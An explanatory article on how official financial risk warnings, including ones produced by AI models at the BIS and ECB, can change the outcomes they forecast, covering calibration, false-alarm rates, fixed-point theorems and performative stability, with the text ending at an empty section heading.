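# Official AI risk warnings that change the outcomes they forecast

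## What an official AI risk warning is and how it can change events

An official risk warning is a public statement by an authority, such as a central bank or a banking supervisor, that a harmful event has become more likely. The warning is model-generated if the risk estimate or the wording comes from a statistical or AI model. Either way, people who read the warning can change whether the event happens by responding to it. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

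Suppose a central bank's model estimates a 5% chance that a mid-sized lender will fail within a year, and the central bank publishes the figure on a Monday morning. Some depositors with more in their accounts than deposit insurance covers decide to move their money, since moving it takes ten minutes and avoids a 5% chance of a loss. The lender sells bonds at a loss to pay them out. News of the losses spreads, more depositors leave, and on Friday the supervisor closes the lender. The 5% figure may have been a very good estimate of the lender's prospects before publication, but it was a poor one afterward. Nobody can observe what would have happened that year if the central bank had not published the figure.

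### The loop from data to retraining

A model uses balance sheets, market prices and supervisors' reports to estimate a lender's risk of failure. A person or a program turns the estimate into a warning, choosing the words and deciding how much of the uncertainty to keep. Once the warning is published, readers form beliefs about the lender and about what other readers will believe. They act on those beliefs, and the lender fails or survives. The central bank's staff score the forecast against that outcome, add the case to their records and retrain the model on the enlarged data before it produces the next round of estimates.

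Retraining can feed the effects of a warning back into the model. Suppose the lender stood out for its many large deposits and its stock of long-dated bonds. The training data now includes the failure of a lender with those features, but probably doesn't record that the central bank had frightened its depositors. The retrained model will rate similar lenders as riskier. If the central bank publishes those higher figures too, it may frighten more depositors and cause more failures, which would then be added to the training data.

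In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe that machine-learning engineers usually encounter these effects as "distribution shift", a change in the data between training and use, and that their standard remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly. This is sensible when the change has outside causes, but when the model's own forecasts cause it, each round of retraining fits the model to data that the previous round helped to shape.

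### Calibration and the Brier score

A single failure cannot show that a 5% forecast was wrong, since events with a 5% chance do happen. Forecasters therefore check many cases together. A model is well calibrated if about one in twenty of the lenders to which it gave a 5% chance of failure do fail, and if its other forecasts match the actual failure rates in the same way. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as a test that any valid probability forecast must pass. It is a fairly weak test on its own, because a model that gave every lender the average failure rate would pass it without helping to tell a weak lender from a strong one.

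The Brier score is more demanding. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 5%:

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the lender fails, and (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if it survives.

Suppose the central bank publishes a 5% chance of failure for each of a hundred lenders, five of which would have failed if it had published nothing. This example uses invented figures but exact arithmetic.

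| Effect of publication | Failures out of 100 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.0475 |
| Frightened depositors cause extra failures | 12 | 0.1105 |
| Lenders repair their finances | 1 | 0.0115 |

The model's estimates are the same in every row. When there is only one failure, the model is badly calibrated because its estimates are five times the frequency the central bank later observed. Yet its Brier score is then the best of the three, since low forecasts score well on rare events. Neither calibration nor the Brier score measures the warning's effect.

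### A warning can fulfil itself, defeat itself or shift the date

A self-fulfilling warning makes the event it predicts more likely. The term "self-fulfilling" goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who tells the story of the Last National Bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is sound in 1932 until its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. As Biggs (2009) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the story is a parable about a fictional bank, and Merton's main subject was racial discrimination. But Merton offered the story as an account of what had happened to hundreds of American banks in the 1930s.

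Merton's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires a prophecy to start out false and then produce the behaviour that makes it true. Under the definition used here, a central bank's 5% forecast qualifies if it raises the real chance of failure, whether or not the forecast is false. Merton also complained that the false prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. A central bank that had published 60% for the lender in the opening example could make the same claim on Friday and cite its Brier score as support.

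A self-defeating warning makes the event it forecasts less likely. Merton described this opposite case in a footnote and called it "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the everyday example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up because drivers switch to it. The effect is usually more welcome when the warning is about a bank, since the owners respond by putting in fresh capital and the bank survives. The public then sees an authority that raised an alarm over nothing, much as some people thought the effort to fix computer clocks had been unnecessary after the year 2000 arrived uneventfully.

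A forecast can also change when an event happens without preventing it. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises (1962) imagines that people hear in May that a boom will continue for some months and will not end in a crash before December. Everyone wants to sell before the crash, so they sell early, and the boom ends sooner than forecast.

Official forecasts usually cover a fixed period, so a warning that only changes when a lender fails can appear to have caused or prevented the failure. Suppose a lender would have failed in the fourteenth month, but a warning brings the failure forward to the third. An evaluator who looks only at the first twelve months will wrongly conclude that the lender would have survived without the warning. Suppose instead that a lender would have failed within those twelve months, but the warning prompts an emergency loan that keeps it open until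 the fourteenth. The same evaluator will wrongly conclude that the warning saved it.

All these reactions can happen at once. Depositors may withdraw their money while the owners add capital and the supervisor arranges a loan, and the outcome depends on who moves faster and with more money.

### The authority, the institutions and the public

The effect of a warning depends a good deal on who reads it, because different readers can respond in different ways. The authority's own supervisors can inspect the lender, restrict its business, lend to it or find a buyer. The lender can raise capital, sell risky assets or line up credit. The only useful thing most members of the public can do is withdraw their money.

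Warnings probably tend to prevent the harm they forecast when they reach people who can reduce the danger, and to bring it about when they reach people who can only get out of its way. This is an inference, not a finding. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports on a letter from the Financial Stability Board, the body that the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that spread across borders. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August and urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for severe disruption. The letter is unlikely to cause the harm it describes, because firms can prepare and savers who read it learn of no particular bank to leave. A warning that names a bank is riskier, as with IndyMac, a Californian lender that failed in July 2008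 after a US senator made public his doubts about it.

A central bank that publishes a warning on its website reaches all these audiences at once, though it can tell the lender and the supervisor first. Governments can also change what the public stands to lose. Merton, who thought self-fulfilling prophecies flourish only where institutions allow them to, pointed to American deposit insurance. An average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after Congress set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the insurance, because the other laws may have contributed and many of the weakest banks had already gone. But insured depositors have much less reason to join a run, since they will get their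 money back even if the bank fails.

### Why an authority's warning differs from a private forecast

Analysts often publish gloomy opinions about banks, usually with little effect. The economist Oskar Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that the forecaster's standing makes a difference. Many of his colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy, but in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") he argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not do it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his argument, any economic forecast "published with authority and reach" would cause economic activity that altered the thing forecast. Parts of the book appeared in English as *Excerpts from 'Wirtschaftsprognose'* (2012).

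He went too far in calling accurate forecasts impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly mild conditions some published forecast will match the outcome it produces, which is called a fixed point. But the observation about authority has held up, and we can be more specific about where a central bank's extra influence comes from.

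Official warnings carry weight partly because supervisors see loan files, liquidity reports and internal audits that no outside analyst sees. If a newspaper columnist says that a lender looks weak, a depositor can check the public accounts and dismiss the claim, but if the supervisor says so, the depositor has to consider that the accounts may leave something out. A supervisor's warning can therefore cause alarm even when its wording is vague or the number it gives is modest.

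When a warning is officially published, everyone also knows that everyone else has seen it. A depositor who privately learns of a 5% risk may leave their money in the bank. If they know that every other large depositor read the figure this morning, they also have to worry about what the others will do, and the others have the same worry. Morgenstern illustrated this kind of regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty will be waiting at the terminus, but Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning never settles. Depositors want to do what the others do, ideally slightly sooner, while Holmes wants to be where Moriarty is not, but in both cases the best action depends on a guess about other people's guesses.

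The authority also controls part of the outcome. It can lend to the bank or close it, so a statement about the bank's chances is also a hint about policy. Readers may take 5% to mean either that the central bank is watching and will step in or that it is preparing to let the bank fail. Depositors' behaviour will depend on which interpretation they settle on.

A central bank's unpublished forecast can change events if a supervisor reads it and sends in inspectors. Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between public predictions, which can change events, and private ones, which cannot, is therefore a little too simple for a central bank. Only a forecast hidden from everyone who could act on it has no effect on the outcome.

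### No documented AI case so far

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI-generated official warning moving a market. The field evidence on how warnings change outcomes comes from statements that people wrote.

Central banks do use such models, mostly to inform their own staff. The European Central Bank has had a machine-learning model of inflation risk since the end of 2022, according to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026). Some of its output has reached the public. Arce and colleagues cite a February 2024 speech by Philip Lane, the bank's chief economist, that discussed the model's risk analysis, and a *Financial Times* article from the same week. This was close to a model-generated warning, but the analysis concerned inflation in the whole euro area, Lane presented it among much other evidence,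 and nobody appears to have traced a market move to it.

The nearest case of an AI-written official alarm changing behaviour is military. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that, during the Iran war, an AI-assisted American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that US forces came close to raiding it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* carries the same story and includes a description of the intelligence report as "entirely false". The intelligence report was an internal document about a present fact, not a public forecast, but it shows that machine-assisted text nearly led officials to take a drastic step without any public panic.

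Official warnings *about* AI are far more common than warnings produced *by* AI, and it is easy to confuse the two. Bailey's letter is a warning about AI. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* reported another from 16 November, when Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI agents could speed up runs on deposits.

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders often cannot tell how a warning was produced. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, points out that humans can make the formal decision entirely themselves while AI shapes the evidence they see. A model could therefore be the source of the most alarming paragraph in a financial stability report without any reader knowing. Mustacchi wants central banks to record what the system produced, who reviewed it and whether anyone overrode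 it. Without such records, researchers studying model-generated warnings would have trouble even finding them.

The record of human-written warnings is a decent guide to the effects of AI warnings if depositors react to the central bank's name, because it should then make little difference whether an economist or a model calculated the 5% figure. But if depositors trust a model's figure more than an official's judgement, or much less, relying on that record could lead us to underestimate or overestimate the effect of an AI warning.

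## How AI models turn data into risk warnings

Economists at central banks have built AI models that could supply the figures or wording for an official warning. One of the most fully described comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks that does research for them. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025, BIS Working Paper 1291) pairs a neural network that forecasts trouble in currency trading with a language model that searches the news for reasons.

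### From market prices to a forecast

A trader can swap euros for yen directly, or buy dollars first and use them to buy yen. If a euro buys either 160.03 yen or 1.10 dollars, and a dollar buys 145.50 yen, the dollar route yields 160.05 yen. Traders exploiting such a gap should normally close it within seconds, so large and persistent gaps suggest that something is stopping them. Aquilina and colleagues measured the gap every minute, calculated how much it varied over each day, and averaged the result over 20 trading days. They treat this measure as an early sign of wider trouble because it has tended to rise around past crises.

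The network forecasts it from 125 daily series, including exchange rates, trading costs, share prices, bond yields and the volatility implied by option prices. Each day the network gives every series a weight. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to one, so a series can gain weight only if others lose it. The network then multiplies each series by its weight divided by the day's largest weight. If three series had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the network would multiply them by 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

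The weighted series go into a memory layer that carries information from one day to the next. Adjustable gates control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. The output is a forecast of the gap measure for a 20-day window that starts 60 business days (about three months) later. Supervisors can look up the weights for any day to see which series the forecast relied on, which isn't possible with most neural networks.

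### How the forecasts did from 2021 to 2024

Aquilina and colleagues trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the next three and a half years. Its forecasts rose ahead of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse. Because the network forecasts so far ahead, any signal about Silicon Valley Bank's collapse on 10 March had to come from data no later than mid-December. A fainter signal preceded the crisis in British pension funds in September 2022. In July 2023 the network forecast larger gaps for October, the month of the "Treasury tantrum", when a jump in US government bond yields unsettled markets.

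The network did not predict the onset of Covid-19, even though its training data included early 2020. *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets* (Gelos, 2025), a speech by one of the co-authors, attributes this to a lack of signals from markets. A model that uses only market data has little chance of detecting a danger that traders haven't noticed.

The successes look less impressive because the network was less accurate than a simple autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values. In this case, that model more or less assumes that the gap measure in three months will be what it is today. Aquilina and colleagues found that the network's errors were larger both over the whole test and on ten dates they had picked as stressful, including the day Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The difference is 39% of the standard deviation of the gap measure over the test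 period. The researchers call this small, but it seems a lot for a model with 125 inputs.

The network was more useful for judging direction. When its forecast rose by one unit, the later outcome rose by about 0.47 units on average, and the forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes. They remained informative when the researchers also included the benchmark's forecasts. A central bank could reasonably use such results to say that friction in the currency market will probably increase, but they would give it little support for publishing a figure.

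Even the result on direction is based on only 43 readings, taken 20 days apart, and a handful of stressful episodes. The researchers also knew how 2021 to 2024 had turned out when they wrote the paper. Hindsight can affect design choices even when the test data are not used in training.

### A language model looks for the reasons

For July 2023, the heavily weighted series included option prices on the Swiss franc, forward prices for the Australian dollar and gaps in two other sets of exchange rates. The researchers gave the names of these series to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, along with about 1,000 news articles from the first half of that month. They asked it which three developments a supervisor should watch most closely. Its first answer was the disagreement over what the US Federal Reserve would do next, which the researchers connect to October's turmoil. The other two were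 a slide in the dollar and a sharp rise in currencies such as the Mexican peso, according to a 2026 article by Gelos and Andreas Schrimpf for the Systemic Risk Centre.

This is weak evidence, because investors disagree about the Federal Reserve in most months and the topic might have made the list whatever happened in October. A fairer test would be to run the same search on months that no stress followed and check whether the answers differed. The exercise also assumes that Gemini's training data included nothing about October 2023. Aquilina and colleagues say the data ended in early 2023, which would be surprisingly early for a model released in 2025. If the data ran later, Gemini could have picked out the right story with hindsight.

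The weights can also mislead a supervisor about where the risk lies. Before UBS took over Credit Suisse, the network put more weight on a measure of euro liquidity and on exchange-rate gaps involving the Swiss franc. None of its inputs described banks directly, so the weights could not identify a Californian lender with nervous depositors. At other times the weights changed considerably while the forecast barely changed. A language model asked for three explanations will still produce three, and their fluency can make a shaky forecast seem reliable in a financial stability report.

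### A second BIS model, built from decision trees

Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) had more success against a simple benchmark in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (BIS Working Paper 1250). They built stress indices for the markets in US government bonds, short-term dollar lending and foreign exchange. They then used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, to predict each index up to a year ahead from as many as 44 predictors. Each tree splits past months into groups, such as months with high or low volatility, and bases its forecast on the outcomes in the group that matches current conditions.

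Since supervisors worry mainly about bad outcomes, the researchers focused on the upper end of the range. A forecast of the 90th percentile is a level that stress should exceed only one time in ten. They scored these forecasts with the quantile loss, which at that percentile adds 0.9 for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. For foreign exchange three months ahead, the random forest's loss was 27% lower than the benchmark's. The random forest also did better than the benchmark for short-term lending at horizons of two months or more. It did not significantly improve on the benchmark for government bonds, the market at the centre of the October 2023 episode.

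Aldasoro and colleagues also tried a conventional linear model with all the predictors. It fitted its training data better than the benchmark did, but its forecasts of new data were worse. At twelve months, its loss for government bonds was 18% higher than the benchmark's. This is a common problem with models that have many predictors, and a reason to be wary of any risk indicator whose makers report only how well it fits past data.

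### SPOT searches the news for possible triggers

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a newer measure called SPOT, short for "severity and probability of triggers". A trigger is an event, such as a war or a bank failure, that could turn an existing weakness into a crisis. In *A SPOT in the dark*, an ECB working paper from July 2026, Kellner, Lang and colleagues ran about 1.07 million *Financial Times* articles from 2005 onwards through GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

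They used three prompts in sequence. The first removed articles that were not mainly about economics or finance, leaving about 654,000. The second screened for articles describing something that could do severe damage to the euro area's economy or financial system within a year, and about 146,000 passed. They used the third to identify the source and timing of the danger in each of these articles and to score its probability and severity from 0 to 3. An April 2025 article about Donald Trump's tariffs received a 3 for both.

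SPOT is the average of probability times severity over all the economic and financial articles. Articles that describe no trigger count as zero. Suppose 1,000 such articles appear in a month and 200 describe triggers, each scored 2 for probability and 2 for severity. Each of the 200 contributes 4, so the month's value is 800 divided by 1,000, or 0.8. Kellner and colleagues smooth the series over three months. Its quarterly average from 2005 to 2025 was 1.06.

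The index peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Adding it to a model of how badly economic growth might turn out improved the model's fit by more than 6% for the next quarter and more than 10% for the next year. But these gains were measured on the same 2005 to 2024 data used to estimate the model. The linear model in the BIS study also fit its estimation data well, but it failed on new data.

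Hindsight is also a concern here because GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023 and covered most of the events in the articles. Kellner and colleagues told it to use only what each article said. They also compared its answers with those of GPT-5-mini, whose training data ended later. The two models agreed on about 83% of articles, whether or not either could have known what happened next. More convincingly, the index jumped again in spring 2026 during the war in the Middle East, well after GPT-4o-mini's training had ended.

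The choice of language model affects the index's level more than its movements over time. In a sample of 100 articles a month, GPT-4o-mini marked 24.2% as describing triggers, while the larger GPT-4o marked 7.8%. The two indices nevertheless tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.85. A central bank that issued a warning whenever SPOT passed a fixed threshold would have to choose a new threshold each time it changed models.

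### What authorities actually use

Both BIS models are research projects. Gelos said that staff still do the news search by hand, and he did not claim to have built the ultimate forecasting tool. According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, slow calculations are an obstacle to using such models in real time.

Some other models are used internally, including the ECB's machine-learning model of inflation risk. The Finnish company Silo AI says in *Machine Learning to identify bank distress at the European Central Bank* that the ECB also still uses an early-warning model for individual banks, which they developed together in 2014. The claim is undated and comes from a firm advertising its own work. If the claim is true, this model is the closest to the opening example of a mid-sized lender, because it rates banks rather than markets.

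SPOT is the most public of these tools. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026), a feature in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* for May 2026, charted the index and reported that geopolitical triggers had spiked again that year. This meets most of the definition of a model-generated warning, although the feature presents the index as a promising research tool, names no bank and gives no probability of a crisis.

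Fell and colleagues also suggest using language models while staff draft the review. The software could compare each chapter's tone with the risk ranking that staff had agreed on, and flag a draft that had become more alarming without any change in the analysis. This matters because the tone of such publications can influence markets.

### Most warnings of rare events are false alarms

Someone has to choose the level above which a model's forecast counts as a warning. A lower level catches more crises but causes more false alarms. Gelos considers avoiding false alarms even more important than forecasting far enough ahead. In a policy brief on the neural network, Aquilina and colleagues argue that its forecasts should produce fewer false alarms because they fluctuate less than the benchmark's. That is plausible, but the brief gives no false alarm rate, and a smooth forecast can also be wrong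 for months at a time.

Because crises are rare, this is a serious problem even for a good model. Suppose a central bank checks for danger 1,000 times, and a crisis follows in 2% of cases. The model detects 80% of the crises and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. These rates are invented, and the counts are calculated from them.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
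| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings precede a crisis, which is about 14%. In symbols, the calculation is:

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

Detecting every crisis would raise the share of correct warnings only to 17%. For half of the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. Real models may do better or worse than the invented one. In slides for another talk, Gelos called machine learning's record on banking crises mixed, with one study finding it poor and two others reporting better results for crises defined more broadly.

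A 14% chance is still seven times the usual risk, and worth a supervisor's attention. The supervisor can make some calls, ask for more data and drop the matter if nothing turns up, so a false alarm takes only a few days' work. If the central bank published the warnings, it would falsely alarm the public 98 times to give notice of 16 crises. If readers take "elevated risk" to mean that a crisis is likely, they may react much more strongly than a 14% chance justifies.

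### Backtests leave out publication

A backtest runs a model on past data to see how well it would have done. No depositor or trader reacted to the neural network's forecast for March 2023, because the researchers calculated it after the event. The test therefore shows how well the network predicts a market in which nobody has seen its forecasts. If a central bank published the forecasts, depositors and traders could react to them, and the test didn't cover those conditions.

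The past data include people's reactions to other warnings and to policy. Aldasoro and colleagues found that their model tended to forecast more stress in short-term lending when the Federal Reserve had been buying fewer government bonds. The model learned this pattern from years when the Federal Reserve chose its purchases without seeing the model's forecasts. If officials began buying bonds whenever the model forecast stress, heavy purchases would start to coincide with high risk, and forecasts based on the old pattern would be misleading.

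Publishing a warning could also change the model's forecasts within a day, long before anyone retrained it. Suppose a central bank announces on Monday that it expects trouble in euro-yen trading. Dealers charge more to trade and option prices jump, perhaps within seconds if AI systems are doing the trading. The model uses those prices as inputs on Tuesday, so its risk forecast may rise again even though the only news was Monday's announcement.

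News coverage of warnings that SPOT informs could in turn affect SPOT. Its second prompt lists warnings among the statements that can mark an article as describing a trigger, and the *Financial Times* reports on central banks' warnings. A prominent article about an ECB warning could therefore raise the index that the ECB consults before its next warning. Kellner and colleagues did not test how much of SPOT comes from coverage of official warnings, but they could do so by removing those articles and recalculating the index.

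A modeller who knew how readers would respond to a warning could try to adjust the published figure to account for it, but a backtest contains no information about that response. Sealing forecasts so that nobody can act on them would keep conditions close to those of the backtest, but the forecasts would then warn no one.

Publishing the warnings would also distort the model's apparent accuracy, as with the hundred lenders in the earlier example. If publishing the false alarms set off five extra crises, a crisis would follow 18% of the 114 warnings instead of 14%, and the model would seem more accurate than it was in its backtest. If supervisors used the 16 correct warnings to prevent eight crises, the share would drop to 7%.

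## When a published forecast can still be correct

A central bank that expects people to react to its forecasts could try to allow for the reaction. Suppose its staff put a lender's risk of failure at 5%, but think that publishing this figure would scare away enough depositors to raise the risk to 8%. They could publish 8% instead, but that would scare away more depositors and raise the risk further. Each correction seems to require another, which is the kind of regress that worried Morgenstern.

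Proofs from 1954 showed that a published forecast can still come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. If one figure is still right after people have reacted to it, a forecaster can publish that figure and doesn't have to keep revising the forecast.

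### The pencil-line argument

The response function, R, gives the actual probability of an event, R(p), when the forecaster publishes the probability p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and p is then called a fixed point.

Simon's argument that a fixed point exists can be shown in a drawing, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. The drawing is a square with the published probability along the bottom and the actual probability up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is a line from the left edge to the right. It must start on or above the diagonal, because no actual probability is below zero, and end on or below it, because none is above 100%. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the published figure at that point is correct.

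The condition about not lifting the pencil is called continuity. It means that a small change in the published figure changes the actual probability only slightly. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public forecasting is not much harder in principle than private forecasting.

### Two lenders with a correct figure

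Take a lender with nervous depositors, whose response function is:

R(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p

The lender's risk of failure is 5% if the central bank publishes a figure of zero, and every ten points on the published figure add six points to the risk. Publishing 5% therefore produces an actual risk of 8%. The forecast is correct at the fixed point, where R(p) = p, which gives 0.4p = 0.05 and p = 12.5%. The central bank would be exactly right if it published 12.5%, but the lender would then be two and a half times as likely to fail as if the central bank had published zero.

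Another lender has owners who add capital when they see a high figure:

R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p

Publishing 30% lowers the risk to 15%, which makes the central bank look alarmist. The fixed point, where the published forecast matches the resulting risk, is 0.30 / 1.5, or 20%. But the lender would be safer if the central bank published 30%. An authority that cared more about the lender than about its forecasting record would be tempted to exaggerate, at least until people realized it was exaggerating.

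In both cases the staff could reach the fixed point by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the lender with nervous depositors, 5% leads to 8%, then 9.8%, then 10.9%, approaching 12.5%. This doesn't always work. If the owners react so strongly that the risk is 0.50 − 1.5p, or zero when that is negative, the fixed point is still 20%, but a forecaster who starts at 25% and keeps correcting will get 12.5%, 31.3%, 3.1%, 45.3% and 0%, and will then alternate between 50% and 0%.

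The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem required such a series of corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. The theorem is about whether a correct figure exists. If the central bank published 20% at the start, it would be right, even if trial and error would never have reached that figure.

### A jump can leave no correct figure

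Now suppose that supervisors step in only when the published risk is 20% or higher. The lender's actual risk is then 30% if the published figure is below 20%, and 5% otherwise. Publishing 19% would be too optimistic, and publishing 20% too pessimistic. No figure is correct, because the response function drops from 30% to 5% at the threshold and never meets the diagonal, where published and actual risk are equal.

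Officials often act on thresholds like this. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances of graduating fall below a cut-off. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 theorem has withstood several challenges to its logic and mathematics. It adds that some critics, such as Henshel in 1995, doubt that societies respond continuously and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. Harel's *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) also concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

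The critics' claim that reactions are rarely smooth seems too strong. Each depositor may withdraw suddenly once the forecast risk reaches a certain level, but if that level differs from person to person, the combined reaction of thousands of depositors can still be fairly smooth. The critics have a better case when one official decides whether to intervene, or when depositors watch each other and withdraw together.

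### Calm and crisis can both be correct

A continuous response can have several fixed points. Suppose depositors mostly ignore low forecasts, react strongly to moderate ones, and have little money left to withdraw when the forecast is high. The invented figures below, joined by straight lines, form a rough S.

| Published risk of failure | Actual risk of failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
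| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% |

The central bank would be right whether it published 5% or 80%. If it published the same figure for a hundred such lenders, about five would fail at 5% and about eighty at 80%. Since both forecasts match what happens, the central bank cannot use calibration to choose between them.

The Brier score favors whichever correct forecast is closer to certainty, regardless of the public's welfare. The expected score of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.16 at 80%, so the calm forecast scores better. If the upper fixed point were 97%, its expected score would be 0.0291, and the crisis forecast would score better.

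The fixed point at 30% is unstable. If the staff start at 29% and keep correcting the figure to match the risk it produces, they will reach 5.6% after five corrections. If they start at 31%, they will reach 74.7%. A two-point difference in the first estimate, well within the error of any real model, would determine whether they ended up forecasting a low or a high risk.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) links the accuracy of a public forecast to the kinds of people who hear it. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible. This is because the forecast determines what people expect, and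 their expectations determine the outcome. The forecaster's main obstacle is then credibility rather than knowledge of the economy.

### What the forecaster would need to know

To calculate a fixed point, the central bank has to know the response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose its staff publish 12.5% for the lender with nervous depositors, but the depositors react only half as strongly as the staff assumed. The response function is then 0.05 + 0.3p, so the actual risk will be 8.75%. A published forecast of about 7.1% would have been correct. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast may exist even if the forecaster can never discover it.

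A slightly wrong forecast can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 work on a farm market in which producers respond to price forecasts. The price swings less and less until it reaches equilibrium if the public forecasts are perfect, but never reaches it if they are imperfect.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. This is a problem for modern risk models, whose main appeal is how much data they use.

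### From a single forecast to a model that retrains

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function can try a method from machine learning, which is to publish a model's forecasts, retrain the model on the outcomes, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field of the same name, shows when this method succeeds.

The distribution map links a model's adjustable settings, θ, to D(θ), the distribution of data that would result from using the model with those settings. For a central bank, D(θ) would describe what characteristics lenders would have and which of them would fail if the bank published that model's forecasts. Different settings give different forecasts, which can change which lenders fail.

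The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a single case, such as a lender and its outcome, ℓ is the error on that case, and E means the average. "Risk" in this formula means expected error, not danger to a bank.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates, meaning the lowest error when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A model is performatively stable if no candidate has a lower error on the data that the stable model's use produces. Unlike the test for optimality, the test for stability judges every candidate on the same data. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model.

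Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a better one exists. But the staff can easily check stability by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether retraining would change it. To check optimality, they would have to know what would have happened under every model they didn't use.

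### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a clue, X, which is either 1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the actual probability is:

0.5 + μX + εθX

The number μ is the clue's real effect on the coin, and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The paper's formulas give a stable setting of μ / (1 − ε) and an optimal setting of μ / (1 − 2ε). The table shows the results when μ and ε are both 0.2.

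| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual rate of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Expected squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower expected squared error than the stable model, even though its forecasts are off by almost seven points and the stable model's are exactly right. Its more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The gap between forecast and reality adds 0.0044 to the error, but the greater predictability reduces it by 0.0086.

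In a banking version of this example, heads could stand for failure, and X could be 1 for weak lenders and −1 for strong ones. The optimal model would then raise the failure rate of weak lenders from 75% under the stable model to 76.7%, and lower that of strong lenders from 25% to 23.3%. Its score is better because its forecasts exaggerate the difference between the two groups, which makes the actual difference larger.

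The staff would not find the optimal model by testing it on their existing data. If they collected data while using the stable model, the optimal model's error on those data would be 0.1944, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. The optimal model does better only after the central bank starts using it and the outcomes shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improvement on existing data "learning" and improvement through a change in the data "steering". A low error after publication could come from either.

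### When retraining settles down

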